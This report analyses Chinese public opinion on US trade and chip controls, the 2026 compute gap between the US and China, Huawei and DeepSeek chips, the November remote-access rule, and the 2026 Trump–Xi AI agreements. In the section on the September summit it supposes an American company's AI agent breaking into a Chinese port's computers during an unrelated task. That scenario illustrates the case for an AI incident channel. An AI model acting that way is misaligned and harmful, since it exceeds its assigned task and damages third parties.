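Unlike a poll, an experiment can separate the effect of news from the views people already held, by showing the news to a random half of respondents and comparing their answers with the rest. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, ran three such experiments on Chinese internet users, in April 2019, July and August 2019, and spring 2021, with around 3,000 people each time. In the first, people rated what China should do about trade barriers on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot). The average was 6.6. It was about two-thirds of a point lower among those who had first read a sentence saying that the United States had raised its own barriers, and 26% of them wanted more protection, compared with 13% of the others. Similar reminders lowered support for open trade by 0.7 of a point in the second experiment and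 by 0.9 in the third, after Biden had replaced Trump.

In the first two surveys, Steinberg and Tan also reminded some respondents of American restrictions on high-technology products. Those respondents were much less likely to favour technology cooperation with foreign firms in general, not only American ones. Any hardening of Chinese opinion after 2022 may therefore have come from anger at the controls, even without a belief that China had beaten them. Anger and confidence rose together after DeepSeek's R1, and researchers cannot separate the two using the 2025 polls.

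Other experiments on technology news have had similar results. In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded some internet users of American sanctions on Chinese technology firms or of the rivalry over AI. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data, which suggests that outside pressure can win a government or company some goodwill at home.

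In its 2025 survey, the Tsinghua center tested how news about trade relations affected views of the United States. People who read no news rated the country 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 after negative news, 48 after positive news and 50 after neutral news. Tone alone would not easily explain the high score after neutral news. Perhaps any calm report was more favourable than what respondents already had in mind.

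A direct test of the vindication story would need an experiment on news of a Chinese technical breakthrough, and none seems to have been published. The closest is a study of 2,236 people by Neo, a political scientist in Singapore, which found that false good news about the economy and air pollution raised support for the Chinese government. News of a new chip might do the same, but higher support for the government would not show whether people want more or less cooperation with Washington.

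Such news might also have little effect because people have heard it before. *Framing Foreign Aid* tested *People's Daily* arguments for foreign aid on 2,959 Chinese respondents and found no average change in their views. *Who Reads Criticism Matters* points out that an experiment also makes everyone read the item, including those who would normally scroll past it. Outside experiments, stories about Huawei's chips probably reach the people who already enjoy them.

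### How far to trust the answers

Chinese survey respondents do not know who will see their answers. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, estimates that about one in ten Chinese citizens is uncomfortable revealing their attitudes toward the regime in a survey, and notes that some treat a survey like a school exam and look for the standard answer.

Researchers use list experiments to estimate support for views that people may misreport when asked directly. One group sees a few harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 70% must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has revealed which statements they chose. In one such study, support for Xi was about 95% when researchers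 asked directly and 65% to 70% by this method. Other studies found a much smaller gap or none.

The 2025 polls asked their questions directly, so some people may have given the official answer instead of their own. The Carter Center and Emory pollsters avoided domestic policy, which should have made people less nervous, but questions about the United States have standard answers too. The official position in 2025 was that China welcomed cooperation and did not fear a fight, so some of the 61% who wanted a balanced approach and the 62% who wanted retaliation may have been repeating it. The question of which economy was stronger had no obvious official answer, and the near-even split suggests that most people gave their own view, which makes the poll's link between perceived strength and cooperation more credible than its headline figures.

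Sampling is a separate problem. Online panels lean towards young, urban and educated people, and some members answer surveys for a living. Quotas for age and region cannot correct for unmeasured traits. The telephone poll did not use an online panel, but its respondents had to talk to a stranger over a state-owned network. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uyghurs.

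Even frank answers depend on what people have been able to read. In the Tsinghua survey, 81% said they learned about other countries from news reports and 70% from social media, both of which are censored. For example, most Chinese coverage of R1 left out Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the chip embargo, so a reader could sincerely believe that DeepSeek had solved the problem.

Online posts are a worse guide than polls. Chen, Ahamd and colleagues (2022) studied posts about the Huawei sanctions on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and found that some users saw the sanctions as a sign that the United States feared losing its technological status. On that view, every new restriction is evidence of Chinese strength. But people who post about Huawei are not typical, and Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, found survey respondents less emotional than people posting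 on the Chinese internet. He also found that hawkishness reflected internal factors more than foreign pressure. This is hard to reconcile with Steinberg and Tan's results, unless pressure affects opinion on trade more than opinion on cooperation generally.

### How far opinion binds Beijing

Chinese officials often tell foreign governments that nationalism at home limits the compromises they can make, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. In 2018 the commerce ministry asked the public how China should respond to Trump's tariff threats, and the leadership later defended its retaliation by saying that the public supported it. Agarwal's *US protectionism hits China hardest* reports a warning, based on Steinberg and Tan's research, that trade concessions made despite strong opposition could provoke a "destabilising domestic backlash".

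There are good reasons to doubt the officials' claim that public opinion constrains them. Negotiators gain by saying they can't concede more, and a government that can delete posts and direct newspapers has more control over public anger than most. The change after the May truce suggests that opinion followed the leaders at least as much as it constrained them. Truex thinks the party's support, though smaller than direct questions suggest, is broad enough to give it freedom to act in a crisis.

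Public opinion probably matters most when a concession is visible and easy to describe as surrender. Only 5% of respondents expected China to make great concessions on trade, so a deal that looked like a great concession would come as a shock. Beijing might find it awkward to explain buying American chips after months of official warnings about them. A hotline for AI accidents would do Beijing much less political harm at home, since few people would notice its terms and most already saw global security as a shared interest.

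## Domestic chips and the widening compute gap, 2026

In the 2025 polls, Chinese people were optimistic about their country's technology and worried about an American blockade, and events in 2026 gave them reason for both. Huawei forecast a large rise in chip sales, and DeepSeek began running its newest models on Huawei's processors. But American companies were adding computing power much faster than Chinese ones, and in November the US government moved to cut off the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had been renting abroad.

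### Huawei's chairman and the backfire claim

In early June 2026 Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, said that American sanctions had unintentionally strengthened China's chip industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei chairman says US sanctions unintentionally triggered China’s massive semiconductor supply chain* (2026). He was looking back on the years since Huawei's Entity Listing, when its engineers developed hundreds of chips under severe constraints. Ren Zhengfei had given the controls no credit in his *People's Daily* interview a year earlier.

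Huawei's sales support Xu's claim. The company forecast about $12 billion in chip revenue for 2026, up 60% from $7.5 billion in 2025. Some of that growth came from Beijing's orders, which had steered customers away from Nvidia, but the revenue figures don't show how much was due to those orders and how much to the American controls. Huawei also profits when its customers cannot buy from Nvidia, so Xu had little reason to dwell on how the controls had hurt those customers.

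A second piece of evidence appeared in September, when TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* drew on Morgan Stanley figures that the South China Morning Post had reported. The bank looked at 229 companies that went public on Shanghai's Star Market, an exchange for technology firms, between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings were companies working on chokepoint technologies, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were close to the chip supply chain.

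These figures show where investors' money was going. A company that raises money to work on a chokepoint has not yet removed it. Chinese regulators also help decide which companies may list, so the rise may partly reflect their priorities. The bank counted listings and did not test whether the controls caused them. The data do not support TechRadar's suggestion that China might no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions ended.

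CSIS makes the same argument more carefully. It concludes that the controls limit China's access to the most advanced technology in the short term while "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified push for self-sufficiency. As evidence, it cites the growing market share of Chinese equipment suppliers and wider use of Chinese AI processors. Chinese companies that lost American suppliers seem to have spent more on research afterwards. Xu confined his remark to the chip industry, where the backfire claim is strongest.

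### The "Tau scaling law"

Huawei still has to make its chips without EUV machines. For decades chipmakers improved their products mainly by shrinking transistors, a trend known as Moore's law. Huawei calls its alternative the "Tau scaling law". The idea is that a chip can keep improving if its signals travel shorter distances, even if its transistors stay the same size. In electronics, tau (τ) usually stands for the time a circuit takes to respond to a change in voltage. For a wire, it is the resistance multiplied by the capacitance, the charge the wire stores per volt. Both grow in proportion to length, so a wire half as long responds four times as fast.

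Huawei plans to shorten the wires by stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. If a designer folds a square block of circuits into two layers, each layer has half the area and its sides are 71% as long. A plain wire across the block then has half the delay, because its delay grows with the square of its length. The real gain is smaller because designers already place amplifiers along long wires. These make the delay proportional to length, so folding would cut it by about 29%.

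The dispute is over whether folding can replace a newer process node. Folding puts more transistors on each square millimetre of the finished chip, giving it a density similar to that of a chip from a more advanced factory. But SMIC still has to make every layer by multiple patterning, so two layers cost about twice as much as one, and a flaw in either can spoil the pair. The heat from both layers also has to escape through half the area. Companies with EUV machines can stack chips too, and TSMC has done so for AMD since 2022. Epoch AI, an American research group that estimates the world's computing capacity, calls LogicFolding a long-term bet and does not expect an Ascend chip to use it until 2030.

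### DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026. Anyone can download it, and developers can run the V4-Pro version on several types of Huawei Ascend system. The company said in December that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). After R1, which Chinese engineers built using Nvidia's chips, V4 and V4.1 show that a leading Chinese developer can serve its customers on Chinese chips.

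That is evidence about inference, and training is harder. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, with official encouragement, had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips. The runs kept failing, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

Training a model and running it for users make different demands on the hardware. A few chips can answer a user's question, and if one fails the system can switch to another. In training, thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, and one failure can halt them all. If each chip failed once in five years, a cluster the size of the one that trained V3 would have about one failure a day, and a cluster of 50,000 would have about 27. Software matters as much as hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*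 describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and will train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they cannot get Western ones.

Some Chinese companies say they have already trained large models on domestic chips. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from the newsletter Tech Buzz China, examines that claim and whether DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei hardware. Meituan would have had enough chips. Even if each did half the work of an H800, 50,000 of them could in principle repeat V3's 57-day training run in about five days. It is less certain that Meituan could keep so many chips working together.

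### How large the gap is

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, up from 19,000 in June 2025. The estimate is based on satellite images, company statements and a model that estimates electricity use from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI judged that one building had opened partly from the blur of moving fans on its roof. In November 2026 it estimated that Horinger had about 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

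Horinger is also weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make. Epoch thinks its buildings contain Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and some of the 910Cs may use the chiplets that TSMC made. A building due in 2028 will use the newer Ascend 950. On Epoch's assumptions, it would hold about 76,000 of them and add the equivalent of 37,000 H100s, so each 950 would have about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. The new building would also use about three-quarters more electricity per unit of computation than the buildings already running.

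The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, in a deliberately generous estimate, that Huawei will make two million AI chips in 2026. It estimates that their combined computing power would still be only 4% of that of Nvidia's total output, and that this share would fall to 2% in 2027 as Nvidia's chips improve.

Epoch AI's estimate is lower because it starts from high-bandwidth memory, which is still in short supply at Huawei. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and that Chinese production will reduce the ratio to 11 by 2028. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios gives a lead of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made, its output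 in 2028 would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chip is five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Feith wants to keep the controls and credits them with much of this lead, but his figures are based on the two companies' published plans.

A broader measure counts all the computing power each country's companies can use. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (Goujon and Reynolds, 2 December 2026) starts from a roughly sixfold gap.

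| What is compared | US lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best single chips, 2026 | 5 to 8 times | Feith |
| Largest US site and Horinger, November 2026 | about 14 times | Epoch AI |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | at least 25 times | Council on Foreign Relations |
| All computing power available to companies | about 6 times | Rhodium Group |

Chinese companies trail American ones in computing power by much less than Huawei trails Nvidia. This is partly because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker. The rest of the difference comes from Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought before the bans, smuggled in afterwards or rented in other countries. Washington's next rule targeted these chips.

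### The November rule

American controls had governed where a chip could go. A data centre in Malaysia that bought Nvidia chips and kept them there had exported nothing to China, even if its only customer was a Chinese AI company using the chips over the internet. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported in August that BIS was working out how common this legal renting was, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it. The Wall Street Journal described giant data centres in Malaysia as a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, pointed out that the US government had largely chosen this system.

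The politics changed in early November, when leaks drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department had reportedly paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over the scandal. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote a rule themselves and directed BIS to issue it. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls "through remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

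BIS filed the rule on 16 November, days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists three main changes. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced American chips if they provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, unless they belong to American companies. Finally, foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip, which closes some of the loopholes that Huawei's shell companies used at TSMC.

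EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain kinds of data-centre access at 12 million on the scale BIS introduced in 2023. This is low, since about 750 H800s would reach it, roughly a third of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, describes the immediate effects. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks put loans for related projects on hold.

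Nanos and colleagues also estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, almost nine times the power capacity of Horinger. Part of their evidence is public. Chinese customs officials record 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwanese officials do, because Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made. Such mismatches are common and include ordinary servers, which are legal. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and only AI servers cost that much. SemiAnalysis sells this data and its full model is private, so outsiders cannot check the 1.5 gigawatts. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026, close to Huawei's forecast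 revenue from all its chips.

If these estimates are roughly right, they support the claim that the controls did not stop China from getting advanced chips. They also weaken the claim that China no longer needs foreign chips, since buyers would have little reason to pay a smuggler's price if a good local substitute existed.

### The protest and the H200 halt

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November. A spokesperson accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. It did not claim that the controls had failed or would help Chinese chipmakers.

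This protest about access to American chips came from a government that had spent more than a year steering its companies away from buying them. The two positions are consistent if Beijing mainly wanted to protect Huawei's market at home. An H200 in a Shanghai data centre takes a sale from Huawei, whereas one in Johor gives a Chinese AI developer computing power without doing so. Beijing may well have been content with renting for that reason, although no official has said so. The November rule ended this compromise.

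Shipments of the H200 had also stopped by the end of the month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had interpreted January's looser licensing as a sign that Washington would replace strict exclusion with managed access. The effect of a halt on China depends on how many chips would otherwise have arrived. IAPS, an American AI policy institute that opposes the sales, calculates in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that exports at the permitted maximum would have raised China's total processing power by more than 250% over its projected level for 2026. With 280,000 H200s, DeepSeek alone would have matched Colossus 2 as it stood in March. Beijing's own reluctance made the maximum unlikely, so the real loss is smaller.

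### "This gap could persist for quite some time"

In 2023 *Global Times* declared American suppression a failure before anyone had taken apart the Mate 60 Pro. Its news article of 30 November 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), had a very different tone. It reported that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had promised tighter controls if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. The second sentence gives Chinese analysts' view that tighter controls "could partly constrain access to advanced computing power", and *Global Times* conceded in the subheading that "frontier training faces challenges".

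Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told *China Daily* in 2023 that the curbs might backfire and in 2025 that they were doing so. But when Tao asked him about a CNBC report that tighter access to Nvidia chips could widen the gap between the best American and Chinese models through 2027, Xiang said, "This gap could persist for quite some time," citing the cost of building large training clusters. He also named the most advanced lithography machines as a remaining bottleneck.

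Xiang then said that China could match or outdo the United States in making practical AI cheap and widely available. Tao supports this with an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June. *The Diplomat* had made a similar argument about DeepSeek in 2025, but at that time *Global Times* was presenting R1 as proof that US restrictions could not hinder innovation. In Xiang's account, the restrictions do hinder China's development of the best models, but China can succeed without having those models.

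The backfire claim persists in a narrower form. Ma Jihua, who expected the 2023 rules to hasten self-reliance, later said that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, said the H200's main strength was inference, which Ascend chips and those of the Chinese company Cambricon can already handle in many cases. Chen's assessment plays down the loss, because the H200 is also good for training.

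The evidence on manufacturing is weaker than it looks. Tao reports that SMIC's monthly capacity rose from 1.02 million wafers to 1.12 million in a year, but that figure covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, most of them old designs, and does not show how many Ascends the company can produce.

The argument for cheap, widespread AI has a further problem abroad, where customers who choose a Chinese model for its price will often run it on Nvidia hardware. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services give Chinese models a platform to spread. This is a success for Chinese developers and awkward for Washington, but it does little to show that China can supply the chips.

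One business story in English does not amount to a change of party line, and *Global Times* could be boasting again next month. But the newspaper seems to have caught up with Chinese executives, who had been saying similar things for much of the year. Technology leaders were already tempering expectations in January because of the shortage of computing power, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026), and Liang told investors the same in May. The newspaper also had a practical reason to change its tone, since readers who have heard that the controls failed will want to know why American models are pulling ahead.

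### Rhodium's scenarios

Whether the gap persists depends on American policy and Chinese chip production, and Goujon and Reynolds model both. In their first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the big US cloud companies. In the second, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. For each scenario, they calculate the gap in 2030 under weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production.

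| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The gap is the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. Expressed as a share, China's computing power in 2027 would be 14% of America's under the transactional policy and 8% under strict enforcement. If the American total is about the same in both cases, strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with roughly 40% less computing power than the transactional policy would. China's factories cannot make up the loss by then, so the result for 2027 depends almost entirely on American policy.

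By 2030, Chinese production matters about as much as access to American chips. Under strict enforcement, strong Chinese production raises the share from 6% to 20%, a gain of 14 percentage points. Under the transactional policy, it raises the share from 20% to 33%, a gain of 13 points. Access to American chips adds about 14 points if Chinese production is weak and 13 if it is strong. These figures are rough because the published ratios are rounded, but they explain why the ratio under the strict policy can be either 17 or 5, since that policy leaves China with only the chips it can make.

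These figures allow a rough test of the backfire claim. If strict controls make Chinese production take off, while easy access to American chips would leave it weak, the gap in 2030 would be 5 times under either policy. Strict enforcement would also have left Chinese developers with much less computing power in 2027. The controls would leave China with more computing power by 2030 only if Chinese factories did better than Rhodium's strong case. Beijing might still prefer the result of strict controls, because Washington could not take away chips that China had made itself.

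Epoch's estimates of memory supply and the 2030 date for the first folded Ascend chip both point towards the weak case. But SMIC has surprised American officials before, and in the CSIS report *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) concludes that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. Goujon and Reynolds expect neither of their scenarios, because they think fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalries in the White House will probably keep Washington from committing fully to either policy.

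How much a large gap in 2027 would matter depends on how soon AI systems can build their own successors without human help. Some American hawks and the AI company Anthropic expect this to happen within a short period, during which the country with the most computing power could gain a decisive lead. Huang and others see it as another step in ordinary progress. In that case, the figures for 2030 and the size of Nvidia's Chinese market matter more. Anthropic also argues that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too, and it sees tighter chip controls as the way to achieve that.

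## The AI agreements of 2026

Anthropic argues that the United States can slow down only if China does too, which assumes that the two governments can agree on something about AI. At the start of 2026, they had held no formal talks on AI since their only round, in Geneva in May 2024. A planned second round dropped off the agenda after Trump returned to office, according to *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai. Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026, and each meeting produced a small step on AI.

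| Meeting | What American officials announced on AI | What Chinese officials announced on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talk of "guardrails" in interviews, nothing in the official fact sheet | A dialogue between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents and a follow-up exchange in November | The same |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions, both in interviews | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

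Only in Washington did both governments put the same commitments in writing.

### Beijing in May

Trump's visit, from 13 to 15 May, was the first by an American president since 2017. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) expressed hope that the two sides would move beyond a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation on AI. Neither government mentioned AI in its main summary of the visit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and two new boards to manage trade and investment. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi describes a relationship of "constructive strategic stability", in which competition stays within proper limits.

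On the flight home, Trump said he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would write a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists, from getting the most powerful models.

On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said, in answer to a journalist's question, that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he called the two countries "leading AI powers" that needed to work together. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington had issued no similar statement. Bessent had already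 said much the same on television, so Beijing was first only in announcing the dialogue officially.

The difference fits what each government wanted from the visit. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, compared the two official accounts and found that Washington emphasised transactions, while Beijing emphasised status and rules of conduct. A dialogue between two leading AI powers gives China standing as a co-author of the rules, but it does not produce transactions such as aircraft sales.

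### Why chips stayed off the agenda

According to CSIS, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. The Fudan researchers quote a softer statement he made to Bloomberg TV, that the controls were "not a major topic". Trump told reporters that the issue "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". The controls may therefore have come up in passing, but nothing suggests the two sides bargained over them.

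*Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, attributes the leaders' avoidance of chip curbs partly to Beijing's "reduced urgency" to win relief as China becomes more self-sufficient. If that is right, it is the clearest case of confidence in domestic chips changing what Chinese diplomats asked for. Nine months earlier, Chinese officials were reportedly asking Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory.

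There are other explanations. Beijing was holding up deliveries of the H200 at the time, and it would have been awkward to demand better chips while refusing the ones on offer. Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to". Chinese officials may also have concluded that asking was pointless, since American negotiators had kept chip controls out of earlier AI talks. The new Board of Trade covers only "non-sensitive goods", which Liu thinks deliberately excludes semiconductors, AI and export controls.

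Whatever the reason, the silence made AI easier to discuss. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer attributes the failure of the Geneva talks to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. China's delegation also included its science and industry ministries, so the mismatch was not complete. Singer argues that Washington should keep rejecting any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. He does not spell out why, but an obvious reason is that Washington could not take back chips it had delivered, while a promise to test models carefully would be hard to check.

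### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company released it only to selected organisations, to help secure their software. Singer wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

Chinese officials were sceptical of the model at first. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum on the Beijing summit that they saw its abilities as American hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Both suspicions had some basis. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic was also campaigning for tighter chip controls. On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, it published a report warning that Chinese laboratories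 could use loopholes in the controls to come within months of American models. The Fudan researchers noted this with some displeasure.

Lee says the scepticism then turned into concern about China's own networks. Beijing worried that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics exposed. The worry makes technical sense, because companies all over the world run much of the same software. An organisation with access to Mythos can look for flaws in that software and fix them, while one without access has to wait for someone else's patch. Attackers can often identify the flaw by comparing the old version with the patched one, which puts anyone slow to install the patch in more danger than before.

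Lee concludes that China has an incentive to support an agreement on misuse, the escalation of cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. She also thinks China will keep promoting AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, because it sees them as a chance to overtake the United States.

Paul Triolo, in the same forum, thought Mythos had sharpened concern in both capitals, and he saw it as a reason for guardrails and crisis channels, where others might see only a reason for more export controls. He suggested that Washington at least consider extending a "protective umbrella" to China, meaning it would include China in shared efforts to harden critical infrastructure. An obvious objection is that Chinese hackers are a large part of the threat to American infrastructure. CSIS describes strong evidence that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have gained footholds in American energy, water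 and communications networks since 2023. Trump seemed untroubled by this after the summit, saying of cyberattacks, "what they do, we do too."

Mythos worried Washington too. Before the trip Bessent called recent progress "a step change in the power of one large language model", and he had warned that AI could help criminals attack American banks. His protocol was meant to keep strong models away from criminals and terrorists, but Lee describes Chinese fear of strong models in the hands of American companies, which such a protocol would do little to address. The protocol could also put China at a disadvantage, since several of its leading developers let anyone download their models, and a government cannot easily stop criminals from using them.

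### Washington in September

On 21 July Reuters reported that the two governments planned to hold AI talks before Xi's visit to Washington, the first under this Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Two days later Trump confirmed that he and Xi would discuss AI, and said that whoever won the AI race was "probably going to win". On 24 July foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out the two presidents' consensus on AI. His answer, which National Business Daily took from Xinhua, does not mention chips.

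Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. "We have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good," he said at the White House, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and he wanted AI to develop "always under human control". On the last day, the White House was the first to announce that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Beijing did not immediately comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

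China confirmed the channel the next day in a one-page statement that an Associated Press report described as "light on details" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The two sides also set an AI dialogue for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The Chinese financial outlet Caixin, citing Xinhua, published the results as a list of eight points and put the AI channel in its headline.

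A channel like this is useful when one government cannot tell an accident from an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese port's computers while carrying out an unrelated task. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers, and China's leaders would have to decide whether to retaliate. A prompt explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. The channel's usefulness therefore depends largely on what counts as an incident, who answers the call, and whether a government has to report what its companies' systems have done.

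Both governments said they had agreed to more than a telephone line. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and to jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Caixin's headline used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

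According to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), the summit launched the AI dialogue but left technology competition unresolved. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

### Shenzhen in November

The US rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies came out on Monday 16 November, three days before the third meeting. China's commerce ministry protested the next day. On Wednesday, Xi met Trump at the airport. Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

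On the same day, Xi told business leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that China had produced large AI models "in large numbers" and that these innovations had reached millions of households. He asked the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI, as Stan reports in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). He also criticised protectionism. He had combined claims of Chinese success, complaints about trade barriers and offers of cooperation in much the same way during his visit to Woodside three years earlier.

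The two presidents talked for about an hour on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they shared a strong interest in "SI" and that "it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He admitted that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control.

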